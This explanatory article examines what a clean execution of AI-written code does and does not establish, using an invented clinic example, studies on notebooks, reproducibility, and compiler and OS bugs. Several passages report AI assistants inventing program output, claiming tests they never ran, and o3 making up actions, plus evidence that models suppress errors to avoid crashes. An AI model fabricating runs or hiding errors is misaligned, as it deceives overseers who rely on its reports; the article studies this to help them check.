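# What a clean run of AI-written code proves, and what it does not

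## What happens when an AI system answers by writing a program?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text a fragment at a time, based on patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. When someone asks for a total or an average, the model can write the number directly in its reply, as it would any other word, or it can write a short program that a computer runs to calculate the number. Researchers call the second method program-aided reasoning, and commercial assistants now use it for spreadsheets, statistics and long calculations.

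An overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to rely on the AI system's work. When the AI system answers with a number from a program, the overseer usually also learns that the program ran without trouble. A clean run is an execution that ends without an uncaught error and returns an output. Whether a clean run is a good reason to rely on the number depends on what each part of the process that writes and runs the program does, though it is easy to treat any clean run as a certificate.

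### From question to output

The model starts from text: the user's question, some description of any attached file, and instructions from the company that runs the service, including a note that a tool for running code is available. It then writes a program, usually in Python. No calculation has happened yet. The model writes the program the same way it would write a paragraph, so the program can just as easily contain a misspelling or a misunderstanding.

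An interpreter, itself a program, does the calculating by reading the AI system's code and carrying out its instructions in order. That code can also call libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, such as SymPy for algebra and pandas for tables. A single line that uses pandas to compute the mean of a column runs a good deal of code that other people wrote, and those people had to decide how to handle awkward cases, such as a column with missing values.

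Companies usually keep the interpreter in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where a bad program can do little harm. The documentation for Anthropic's *code execution tool*, which lets the Claude models run programs, describes a typical one. It comes with Python and a set of common libraries, and the user can upload files, such as a table in the plain-text CSV format. The sandbox has no internet connection, so the model can use only the libraries already installed.

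After a run, the tool returns whatever the program printed, any error messages, and a number called the exit status. GNU's *Exit status*, a page from the manual for a widely used set of system commands, describes the convention that zero indicates success and any other number indicates failure, though a few commands give the numbers other meanings.

*Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the Python tutorial, distinguishes two main kinds of error. A syntax error means that the interpreter could not parse the text, perhaps because a colon is missing. An exception is an error that occurs while the interpreter carries out a well-formed instruction, such as a division by zero. If the program includes instructions for handling the exception, it carries on. Otherwise, it stops with an error message. In an example from an older edition of Anthropic's documentation, a program refers to a variable that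 it never defined. The printed output is empty, the error message names the undefined variable, and the exit status is 1.

The model receives all of this as text. If the text contains an error message, the model can correct the program and try again. If it contains a number and an exit status of zero, little in it prompts the model to recheck the program, and the model normally puts the number in a sentence for the user.

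Before relying on a run, an overseer should check that it took place. Anthropic notes that Claude answers some requests without running code, and advises users to ask for a run explicitly in borderline cases. Assistants with no interpreter have sometimes responded as if they had one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 Python-related conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chat service that could not execute code. In 84 of them, the user asked the assistant to run code or to supply the literal output of a run. A rough text search found an explicit correction, such as "I cannot run code", in 35.7% of the 84. In some of the others, the assistant made up the output. Elsewhere in the same logs, a user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The assistant wrote a script, followed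 by a block headed "Output" that gave two combinations. One included a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the list. The models behind that service, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old, and the service gave them no tools. Still, an overseer should look for the tool's own record of the command and its result, because a model can write a convincing imitation of both.

### Where the method came from

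Until late 2022, the standard way to get better answers to numerical questions was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in prose before answering. This helped a good deal, but the model still had to do the arithmetic itself. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of why that is a bad idea. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it will correctly solve a problem that needs 50 additions in a row with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A Python loop handles the same problem in a few lines.

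To fix this, they had the model write the loop. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had posted nearly the same idea shortly before in *PAL* (program-aided language models). Both groups showed a model a few worked examples, each pairing a question with a Python program instead of a prose solution, and then gave it a new question. In one PAL example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program sets `money_initial` to 23, `bagels` to 5 and `bagel_cost` to 3, multiplies the last two, and subtracts the product from `money_initial`. The answer, 8, appears nowhere in the text and is computed only when the interpreter runs the program.

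Gao and colleagues tested this mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% with chain-of-thought prompting and 72.0% with PAL. The gap widened when they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL fell only to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 questions they compared across both versions, the model's prose reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers. So in most of these cases the model failed at the arithmetic rather than at working out which steps to take.

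In a test by Gao and colleagues, most of the benefit of writing a program came from running it, rather than from any more careful thinking that writing Python might prompt. When Codex wrote the program but also had to work out the result without an interpreter, its score on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%.

Chen and colleagues reported an average gain over chain-of-thought of around 12 percentage points. The gains were largest on questions about company accounts, where the figures run into the millions. On one such benchmark, FinQA, Codex's score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. With GPT-4, a stronger model, the advantage on grade-school problems shrank to 5.2 points (97.2% against 92.0%), but on FinQA it was still 15.8 points (74.0% against 58.2%). These scores are now of historical interest only, but the division of labour has lasted and spread well beyond arithmetic. *Agentic Tool Use in Large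 Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces it from these two papers to programs that analyse images, control robots, or serve as tools that an AI agent writes for its own later use.

Having a model write a program appeals to an overseer because an interpreter, which is very good at arithmetic, does the calculation. A model reasoning in prose can write five sensible sentences and then a number that does not follow from them, whereas a program's output comes from the steps in its text. An overseer can read those steps, change an input, run the program again, or pass it to a colleague. The program also stays the same once written, while a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

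Gao and colleagues state that the final answer is accurate "given the correctly predicted programmatic steps", so the answer can still be wrong if those steps are wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures of their method on questions about financial tables. In 47%, the program had put wrong values into its variables; in 33%, it had the wrong logic; and in 15%, it had both problems. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. None of these categories is miscalculation, because using an interpreter had removed that problem but not the others.

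The PAL paper contains an example of this, apparently by accident. Its opening illustration of a chain-of-thought failure is about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. The model computes 200 − 132 − 6 and answers 62. The subtraction is correct, but the returned loaves should have been added, which gives 74. Had the model written the same expression in Python, the interpreter would have returned 62 and an exit status of zero. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, says more generally that the interpreter does not check for errors in translating a problem into code.

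The interpreter has no specification, which is a statement of what the program is supposed to compute. In a benchmark, the question and its stored answer serve as the specification, and the researchers compare the program's output with the answer afterwards. In ordinary use, the question is often the only specification, and the interpreter is not given the question. Python also treats variable names as arbitrary labels, so a variable called `money_left` will hold whatever the program puts in it. Meaningful names help human readers, and evidently they also help the model write the right program. When Chen and colleagues had the model use `a`, `b` and `c` instead, its score on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%.

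Overseers now face this situation on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own, and it counts lines of production code, which are checked more than a program that answers one question and is then discarded. But the company also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If review is a bottleneck even among professional programmers, it is unlikely that most people who ask an assistant about a spreadsheet read the program at all.

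### Five patients and a five-line program

A small invented case makes the problem easier to see. The manager of a clinic has a file, dated 9 May 2026, that lists five patients. She gives it to an AI assistant and asks: "What was the average wait of patients referred in March?" The file looks like this:

| patient | referred | seen | wait_days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026-03-01 | 2026-03-11 | 10 |
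| B | 2026-03-05 | 2026-03-25 | 20 |
| C | 2026-03-20 | 2026-04-19 | 30 |
| D | 2026-03-10 | | |
| E | 2026-02-20 | 2026-03-12 | 20 |

Nobody has seen patient D yet, so the last two cells in that row are blank. D had been waiting 60 days by the date of the file, but that number does not appear in the table. Patient E's appointment was in March, but the referral came in February.

The assistant writes this program:

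```python
import pandas as pd
table = pd.read_csv("waits.csv", parse_dates=["referred"])
march = table[table["referred"].dt.month == 3]
average = march["wait_days"].mean()
print(average)
```

The first line loads the pandas library. The second reads the file into a table, treating the `referred` column as dates and recording blank cells as missing values. The third keeps rows A, B, C and D, whose referral dates fall in the third month, and drops E. The fourth takes the mean of the `wait_days` column for the remaining rows, and the fifth prints it.

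Four rows go into that mean, but only three of them contain a number. The program has no instruction about the fourth. The decision lies in the library: according to the documentation of pandas, the `mean` function has a setting called `skipna`, which leaves missing values out of the calculation and is on unless the programmer turns it off. So pandas skips patient D, adds 10, 20 and 30, and divides by three. The program prints

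```text
20.0
```

and ends with an exit status of zero and no error message. It is a clean run. The assistant tells the manager that the average wait was 20 days.

Someone else with the same question and the same file might have written a different program and got a different number. The manager has only this program. She can read its five lines, run them again, and get the same 20.0. What has she learned from that printout?

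## What exactly does a clean run establish?

The manager has learned that these five lines, given this file on this computer, produce 20.0. To state this exactly, call the program text P, the input x and the output y. Call the execution environment E, meaning everything besides the program text and the input that shapes the output: the interpreter, libraries, operating system, hardware and settings. A clean run establishes one equation:

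```text
run(P, x, E) = y
```

In the clinic example, P is the five-line program, x is `waits.csv`, E is the sandbox with its copies of Python and pandas, and y is the printed 20.0. E also includes the processor, so the equation would hold even if a faulty processor made y differ from the result the code specifies.

E is easy to forget because it isn't visible on the page. *Safe by Accident* (2026) gives an example in which E determines how much money a customer receives. A model writes a program that refunds a customer by making changes to a database. In the default mode of Python's database library, the changes take effect only when the program confirms them at the end. If the program crashes halfway and someone runs it again, the customer gets one refund. In another mode, called autocommit, each change takes effect immediately, so the same crash and rerun give the customer two refunds.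 For every model in the study, more than half of the database code that survived a crash did so only because of the library's default. Anyone who tested that code in the default mode would have credited it with protection that the library provided.

Several smaller facts follow from the equation. For the clinic's program they are:

- Python could parse the text.
- Every name that Python looked up along the way existed, including the function `read_csv` and the column `wait_days`.
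- The program halted on this file.
- No error went uncaught.
- The output was 20.0.

These facts rule out some common mistakes. If the model had invented a pandas function or misremembered the name of a column, the run would have ended with an error message. But Python looks up a name only when it reaches the instruction that uses it. Suppose the program ended like this:

```python
if average > 90:
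    print("Tell the", directer)
print(average)
```

`directer` is a misspelling, and the program never defines it. When the average is 20, Python skips the second line and the run is clean. The first file with an average above 90 will crash the program.

### One input and all inputs

"This program computes the average wait of patients referred in March" is a much larger claim than the equation. It means that run(P, x, E) is the right average for every file x with the same layout, and one clean run covers only one such file.

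The clinic's program shows how one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Its third line checks the month of each referral but not the year. This makes no difference in the manager's file, because every referral dates from 2026. If she runs the program next spring on a file that goes back two years, it will combine March 2026 and March 2027 into a single average without reporting an error.

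More clean runs add evidence that the code works, but they do not prove that it works on every input, because each run confirms only the case that someone tried. A single failure is enough to disprove that claim. As the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed, testing can show that a program has bugs, but not that it has none.

A loop from Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, makes this vivid. It is in the C language:

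```c
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

Here x is a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295, and subtracting past 0 wraps around to the top of that range. If x starts at 10, the loop halts after five passes. If x starts at 11, it goes down to 1, wraps around to 4,294,967,295, and keeps cycling through the odd numbers forever. Someone who tried 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 would see four clean runs of a program that hangs on half of all possible inputs.

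Bayer and colleagues gave 14 language models 500 questions of this kind. Each contained a C program and a property, such as "always terminates", and the model had to decide whether the property held. On the loop above, Mistral Large 3 identified the wrapping but concluded that x would reach zero anyway. In another program, the loop ran until an arbitrary yes-or-no value was yes. The same model answered that the program would terminate, because the value could be yes at any point. This answer confused "can terminate" with "must terminate". When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the wrong answers by cause, it attributed 66 of the 136 missed cases of non-termination to this confusion. The count is approximate, since a model did the sorting. The same mistake is easy to make after a clean run, because the run does prove that the program can terminate.

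The results of Bayer and colleagues give an overseer reason to be cautious when a model says that a program works on every input. All 14 models recognised at least 84% of the cases in which a property held, but four caught fewer than half of the cases in which it did not. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 92.0% of those cases overall and 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. The models had to answer without an extended reasoning step, so they might do better in ordinary use. The most common reason for missing a violation, accounting for 44% of misses, was that the model failed to identify the input or path that triggers it.

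The manager may not need the larger claim. She asked one question about one file, so one run is enough, as long as 20.0 is the figure she thinks it is. She needs the larger claim once she saves the program to use every month.

### What a clean run can hide

A run counts as clean if no error goes uncaught, but something can still have gone wrong. The program may have caught an error and carried on, or produced a bad value without raising an error. The clinic's file alone shows several ways this happens.

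Suppose the assistant had read the waits of the four March patients as text and converted them to numbers one at a time:

```python
waits = []
for cell in ["10", "20", "30", ""]:
    try:
        waits.append(float(cell))
    except ValueError:
        waits.append(0)
print(sum(waits) / len(waits))
```

Python cannot turn patient D's blank cell into a number, so it raises an error. The program catches the error and counts the wait as zero days, although patient D has been waiting for 60. It then prints 15.0.

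Rows can also disappear when a program reads a file. A CSV file separates its columns with commas, so a stray comma at the end of patient C's row gives that row one column too many. By default, pandas stops with an error when it meets such a row. A model that has just received this error can make it go away with one extra setting:

```python
table = pd.read_csv("waits.csv", parse_dates=["referred"],
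                    on_bad_lines="skip")
```

Patient C is now missing from the table, so the rest of the program averages A and B and prints 15.0 again, but for a different reason.

Warnings are messages that do not stop a program or change its exit status, and a program can switch them off:

```python
import warnings
warnings.filterwarnings("ignore")
march[march["patient"] == "D"]["wait_days"] = 60
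print(march["wait_days"].mean())
```

The third line enters D's 60 days in a copy of D's row and leaves the `march` table unchanged, although it looks as if it updates the table. Pandas normally prints a warning about this, but here the user sees only 20.0. The average with D included would be 30.0.

A missing number can also travel a long way through a program. Python and pandas can represent it by a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Adding to NaN gives NaN, with no error, and asking whether NaN is greater than something gives the answer "false". If the clinic has a target of 25 days, the assistant might write:

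```python
average = march["wait_days"].mean(skipna=False)
if average > 25:
    print("Over target")
else:
    print("Within target")
```

With `skipna` turned off, D's blank makes the whole average NaN. The comparison comes out false, and the program prints "Within target".

Finally, a program need not use its input at all:

```python
print(20.0)
```

This produces the same output and exit status as the original five lines. The manager could expose it by changing a number in the file and running the code again, but the printout gives her no reason to try.

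In all of these cases, run(P, x, E) = y is true. Someone who can read Python would spot most of the problems in the code, but someone who saw only the output would miss them all.

Some evidence suggests that models write the first kind of code more often than people do. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) used a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns to compare 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner flagged suppressed errors 263 times in the AI files and 185 times in the human ones, a ratio of about 1.4. It flagged fallbacks scattered through the code about equally often, 33 times in the AI files and 35 in the human ones.

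The evidence is modest. Parris worked alone and built the scanner himself, and some of the patterns it flags are deliberate and harmless. The AI and human files might also come from different kinds of software. In his earlier pilot, with 300 files on each side, AI and human Python files had about the same number of serious findings (0.11 per file for AI, 0.12 for people). In the larger comparison, the AI files had more than twice as many (0.293 against 0.129). Parris suggests that training causes the difference, because human raters penalize a program that crashes more than one that returns a wrong value, so models learn to avoid crashes. This is plausible, but he has not yet compared models before and after such training. The human files also had many suppressed errors, so an overseer has reason to look for them whoever wrote the code.

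The same problem affects AI agents that act on the results of their own runs. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes an agent that tried to edit a program with a find-and-replace command. The search text was not in the file, so the command changed nothing, but it still returned an exit status of zero. When the tests kept failing, the agent concluded that its idea was wrong and replaced it with a worse one.

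*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one LLM agent system in daily use, reports a more extreme case. The code for 67 of the system's automatic checks was stored in a field with a different name from the one the checking program read. Python therefore ran an empty program for each check, and all 67 passed for months. Someone found the fault only after testing a new check by deliberately breaking what it was supposed to guard and seeing the check still pass. An overseer can test any program that reports success in the same way, by giving it an input on which it should fail.

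### When the visible program explains the output

In the cases so far, the program shown was the one that ran, and nothing else ran. An overseer who sees a program and a number side by side cannot assume this.

A reported run may never have happened. The chat service that O'Brien and colleagues studied had no interpreter, but when one user asked for the result of some code, the model replied, "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code", and invented the output. Another user pasted in a table and asked for correlations. The model wrote a script and then listed coefficients and significance values that no program had computed. A third user asked the model to test its code before handing it over, and the model claimed to have tested it on another website. O'Brien and colleagues describe such cases but do not count them.

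One user did check, by running a script the model had supplied to count the parameters of a neural network. The script returned 6,565,536, but the model had given 7,155,072 as its own answer. O'Brien and colleagues also quote a technical report that found the same problem in o3, a later OpenAI model, which frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken. For most purposes, a log that the execution service writes and the model cannot edit is enough to establish whether a run took place. Overseers who do not trust the service either need cryptographic proof.

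Even if a run took place, earlier runs may have affected it. Many data analysts work in notebooks, of which the most popular kind is Jupyter. A notebook is a document made up of cells, each with a piece of code and its latest output. The interpreter stays on in the background and remembers every variable, and the user can run the cells in any order. Here is a notebook with two cells:

```python
# first cell
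waits = [10, 20, 30]
```

```python
# second cell
print(sum(waits) / len(waits))
```

Anyone who reads this will expect 20.0. But suppose there was once a cell between these two with the line `waits.append(60)`, which adds patient D's wait to the list. The analyst ran all three cells in order, then decided to leave D out and deleted the middle cell. Deleting a cell removes its text but does not undo what it did, so the list still holds four numbers, and the notebook prints 30.0 when the analyst runs the last cell again. If the analyst had run the middle cell twice before deleting it, the answer would be 36.0. A colleague who runs the same two cells in a fresh session gets 20.0.

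Researchers call this hidden state. It often leaves a trace, though few people look for it. Jupyter numbers each execution, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that rerunning or removing cells makes the numbers skip. In the example, the two remaining cells would be numbered 1 and 4.

*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) defines a notebook as output consistent if its recorded outputs match what its current cells would produce when run from top to bottom, starting with nothing in memory. The study used a tool that flags any cell whose output could come to depend on the order in which the user runs cells. In 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a data science competition site, the tool flagged 203 cells. For at least 126 of these (62%), rerunning cells changed a visible output so that the notebook was no longer output consistent.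 Another 21% altered something in memory without any visible effect, and 5% were false alarms. These figures show how easily rerunning a cell can make a notebook go wrong, but not that 62% of the saved outputs were wrong.

In their main example, a scientist analyzing air quality multiplies the sensor readings by 1.8 to correct them, then decides 1.85 would be better, edits the notebook cell and reruns it. The cell now multiplies the already corrected readings, so the total correction is 1.8 × 1.85, or 3.33. The resulting chart shows unhealthy air, and nothing in the notebook looks wrong.

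Some newer notebook systems are designed to prevent this, though it is not clear that they fully succeed. *Plainbook* (2026) credits two of them, Marimo and Pluto, with eliminating hidden state. Marimo tracks which cells depend on which variables, and deleting a cell also removes the variables it introduced. Freund and colleagues object that Marimo does not detect when a cell changes a table in place, as the correction above does, and so can still apply the correction twice. The safest remedy is still to restart the interpreter and run everything from the top. This takes seconds for a five-line program but can take hours for an analysis that loads a large dataset or trains a model, so people skip it.

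AI assistants can have the same problem even when there is no notebook on the screen. If an assistant keeps one interpreter open throughout a long conversation, its latest program may depend on a variable set by a program it ran an hour earlier.

A program may also draw on something that is neither in its text nor in the file. Suppose the assistant had decided to count D's wait up to the present day:

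```python
wait_d = (pd.Timestamp.today() - pd.Timestamp("2026-03-10")).days
print((10 + 20 + 30 + wait_d) / 4)
```

This code prints 30.0 on 9 May 2026 and 30.25 on 10 May. The code, computer and libraries are the same on both days, but the output also depends on the clock, which is a hidden input.

Random numbers can also change the result from one run to the next. A computer usually generates them by a formula from a starting number called a seed, which differs on each run unless the program fixes it. Without a fixed seed, a program that picks a random sample of patients will give a slightly different average each time. Anything that comes over the network can also change between runs. A sandbox without internet access, like the one in Anthropic's documentation, prevents that, but the clock and the seed can still vary.

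A particular computer's settings can act in the same way. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* describes a model's patch that looked up a folder in the system's settings and, if it found nothing there, defaulted to a location specific to Linux.

Hidden inputs are not a problem once someone fixes or records them. The date, the seed and a saved copy of the downloaded page then become part of x or E, and the equation again determines a single y.

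### What happens when people rerun code

These conditions fail often enough that researchers who rerun other people's code regularly get no results. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an older study of notebooks on GitHub, which found that 24.11% were reproducible and only 4.03% gave the same results as the original run. Most failures came from runtime errors, often because a library or data file was missing. People wrote those notebooks well before AI assistants were common.

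Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, ran a similar test on AI-written projects. They gave 100 tasks to each of three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked for everything someone else would need to run the result, including a complete list of libraries with their versions. They then tried each of the 300 projects on a machine reset each time to the same 91 software packages, adding only the libraries the agent had listed.

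Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without any help. The rate depended heavily on the language:

| Language | Projects | Ran without help |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 120 | 89.2% |
| JavaScript | 105 | 61.9% |
| Java | 75 | 44.0% |

Missing libraries explained only a minority of the failures. Most came from faults in the code itself, such as bad syntax, wrong file paths and variables without a value. The agents are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The tasks ranged from data analysis scripts to web servers and business applications with databases. A five-line script like the clinic's, which needs only one library, may have a better chance of running than the average project. But the researchers counted any project that ran as a success, even if it did the wrong thing.

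Vangala and colleagues also found that a typical project listed 3 libraries but needed 37 packages when it ran, because each library relies on others, which have their own dependencies. An overseer who records only the libraries named in the program has therefore recorded only a small part of E.

If a rerun fails, the original claim may still be true, because the two runs took place in different environments and the equation covers only the first. But the overseer can no longer confirm it. If a rerun succeeds and gives the same output, the original output is very unlikely to have been invented. If the second session was fresh, the output is also very unlikely to have come from a leftover variable. The agreement doesn't show that the number answers the question, since `print(20.0)` gives the same output on every rerun.

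### What to record

For someone else to confirm that run(P, x, E) = y, they need to know what P, x, E and y were. A short record is enough:

| Record | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The execution service's own log of the command, the output, any warnings and the exit status | A run that the model made up |
| A hash of the program | A later change to the code |
| A hash of each input file | A later change to the data |
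| The versions of Python and of every installed package | A library that behaves differently elsewhere |
| The date and time, the random seed, relevant settings and copies of anything downloaded | Hidden inputs |
| The output of a second run from a clean state | Leftovers from earlier code |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from the contents of a file. If anyone changes even one character of `waits.csv`, its hash changes, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same file. Most of the record is easy to make. On Linux, `sha256sum` prints the hashes, and `pip freeze` lists the installed Python packages with their versions. Neither command records the operating system, which the overseer can preserve by saving an image of the whole sandbox.

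The second run should use a new interpreter, with only the recorded program and files in place. If it gives a different number even though the hashes and versions match, the record is still missing some input, and the first things to check are the clock and the random seed. If it gives the same number, the overseer has good grounds to believe that the visible program produced it. A third or fourth run adds little, because a program that counts patient D's wait as zero days will do so every time.

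## Which components must be trusted for the output to follow from the program?

A record like this lets someone else confirm that run(P, x, E) = y, but y could still differ from what the program text specifies. If the sandbox's copy of pandas added up columns incorrectly, the manager's second run would use the same copy and print the same wrong number, and every hash and version would match. The manager has to trust the components that ran the program to get from "this run printed 20.0" to "20.0 is the mean of the recorded waits for March referrals".

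### A term from computer security

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that everyone has to rely on. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1980s criteria for evaluating computers that handle secrets, defined it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. On an office server, the base includes the code that checks passwords, but not a calendar program that the rest of the system stops from opening other people's files. Calling a component "trusted" means that security depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. Designers try to keep the base small because someone has to examine all of it.

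For a calculation, the requirement that the output follow from the program text takes the place of the security policy. The trusted computing base is then the set of components whose faults could make the output differ from what the program text specifies without anyone noticing. A component that always crashes when it fails is outside this set, because a crash delays the overseer but does not mislead her.

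The program itself does not need to be trusted. If its third line picks the wrong month, the output still follows from the program. The model that wrote the program normally doesn't need to be trusted either, because the interpreter runs the same code the same way whoever wrote it.

Even so, the trusted base for a short program is large. It includes every package the program's libraries depend on, as well as the interpreter, the operating system and the hardware.

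### Reading the data

Pandas must convert the text in `waits.csv` into dates and numbers before it can average anything. A fault at this stage usually produces a normal-looking table with slightly different contents. For example, pandas reads the letters "NA" as a missing value unless the programmer turns this off. If the clinic listed patients by their initials, Nora Adams's entry would become blank, and a program that counted the entries in the patient column would give a total one too low. The documentation lists this behaviour, so it isn't a defect, but the program text doesn't show it.

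In autumn 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 coronavirus cases out of the United Kingdom's daily totals. It had loaded laboratory results into an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows per sheet, and the rows beyond the limit did not fit. The totals still looked plausible. Comparing the number of rows in the source files with the number in the spreadsheets would have exposed the problem.

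### Libraries

A fault in a library typically produces a number of the right kind and roughly the right size. The manager can check the mean of three waits in her head, but she would need a second piece of software to check the mean of 300,000.

A library can give a surprising result and still be working correctly. For waits of 10, 20 and 30 days, pandas gives a standard deviation of 10.0, while NumPy, the numerical library that pandas is built on, gives 8.16. By default, pandas divides by one less than the number of values, while NumPy divides by the number itself. Both defaults are documented, so choosing between them is part of writing the program.

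Faults are harder to spot in machine-learning frameworks, the libraries for building and running neural networks. Often nobody knows the right output in advance, and a network with a wrong calculation may still work, only less well, so the fault looks like an ordinary disappointing result.

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the company's systems. One was in XLA, a compiler that translates neural-network calculations into instructions for TPUs, Google's AI chips. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next fragment of text. The code used a fast method for finding the most probable candidates, which XLA translated incorrectly because of a latent bug. According to InfoQ (2025), this affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

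Another of the three faults, a misconfiguration, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Because the symptoms differed across hardware platforms, the complaints did not indicate a single cause.

For the clinic's program, this machinery lies outside the trusted base. A fault there can change which program Claude writes, but the interpreter still runs the text it receives. The machinery becomes part of the trusted base if the program itself calls a language model, for example to sort patients' comments into complaints and compliments. A fault could also change the number when Claude copies the 20.0 into its reply, so an overseer should read it in the tool's log.

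### Interpreter and compiler

The usual Python interpreter is written in C. A compiler has to translate it into processor instructions before it can run, so a faulty compiler can produce a faulty interpreter from correct source code. A Python program that looks right can then return a wrong value. Sometimes that value changes when someone recompiles the same interpreter source with different settings.

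Such faults turned out to be common when researchers looked for them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, and much of the difficulty was in avoiding the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined and the 52 for which it lets the compiler choose.

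"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which were reported to 11 compiler teams. They included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One example program checks whether 1 is greater than 255. When compiled with the version of GCC that came with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux, it returned true at every optimization setting. Standard GCC did not have this bug, but Ubuntu had shipped a heavily modified copy. An overseer who recorded only "GCC" and a version number might have missed the difference.

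Yang and colleagues also compiled a million random programs with 11 versions of GCC and 10 of LLVM. The rate of wrong-code errors in GCC ranged from about 1 in 18,500 to 1 in 2,300, depending on the version. LLVM was then a younger project, and its rate varied far more, from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 13. These rates are a poor guide to everyday code, since Csmith deliberately combines features of C in ways that people rarely do, and the versions tested are now more than 15 years old. But they show that a compiler can pass its own fixed test suite and still contain many faults.

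CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning, did much better. Csmith still found six silent errors in it, all in the part that the proof did not yet cover. One made the comparison −1 ≤ 1 evaluate to false. After the developers fixed the known problems and extended the proof, Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to look for more wrong-code errors and found none. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later pointed out that the proof is only as good as its formal descriptions of C and of the processor, so those descriptions must still be trusted.

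### The operating system

The operating system opens files, supplies memory and starts programs. If two operating systems do one of these things differently, the same code and data can give different answers on two computers, with no error on either.

This happened to chemists who were working out the structures of compounds from a cyanobacterium. They measured the compounds by nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives a number called a chemical shift for atoms in a molecule. They then calculated the shifts each candidate structure should have and looked for the best match. The candidates were hard to tell apart because each compound could have any of eight arrangements that differ only in how the same atoms sit in space.

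For the calculation they used a set of Python scripts that Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye had published in 2014. A flexible molecule moves between several shapes, and its predicted shift is an average over them:

```text
predicted shift = w1 × shift1 + w2 × shift2 + ...
```

Each weight w depends on the energy of that shape, because a molecule spends more time in shapes with low energy. The energies were in one set of files and the shifts in another, so the scripts had to pair them up. A contributor to *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*, a discussion on the Python forum, gives a simplified version of how they did it. With different file names, it looks like this:

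```python
for energy, shift in zip(glob("*.energy"), glob("*.shift")):
    ...
```

`glob` lists the files whose names match a pattern, and `zip` pairs the files in two lists by position. If both lists are in alphabetical order, every shape gets its own energy. But `glob` returns files in whatever order the system supplies, which on some systems is not alphabetical.

Suppose a molecule spends 90% of its time in a shape with a shift of 170 and 10% in one with a shift of 180. The correct average shift is 171, but if the files are mispaired, the program prints 179.

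In 2019, Neupane, Neupane and colleagues reported that the calculated shifts depended on the operating system. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies* gives the results for one calculation:

| Operating system | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 | 172.4 |

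Mavericks and Mojave are both versions of macOS, so a chemist who upgraded a Mac could have got a different answer without changing the scripts.

Philip Williams, who led the team, estimated that the problem might have affected 150 to 160 studies. This is an upper limit because, according to Chemistry World, the figure comes from citations, and some papers probably cited the scripts without using them. The errors in Williams's own case were below one part per million, the unit for chemical shifts, but a worse mispairing could produce a larger error. The affected papers are hard to find because authors seldom state which operating system they used, ChemistryViews reports. The team made a simple repair to the scripts, which now sort the files and alert the user to potential problems.

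### Processor and memory

The processor does the arithmetic, and a fault in it can produce a wrong quotient. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium got certain divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives 1.33382, but an affected Pentium gave 1.33374. Every chip of that design had the same fault, so rerunning the division on another one would have given the same wrong answer.

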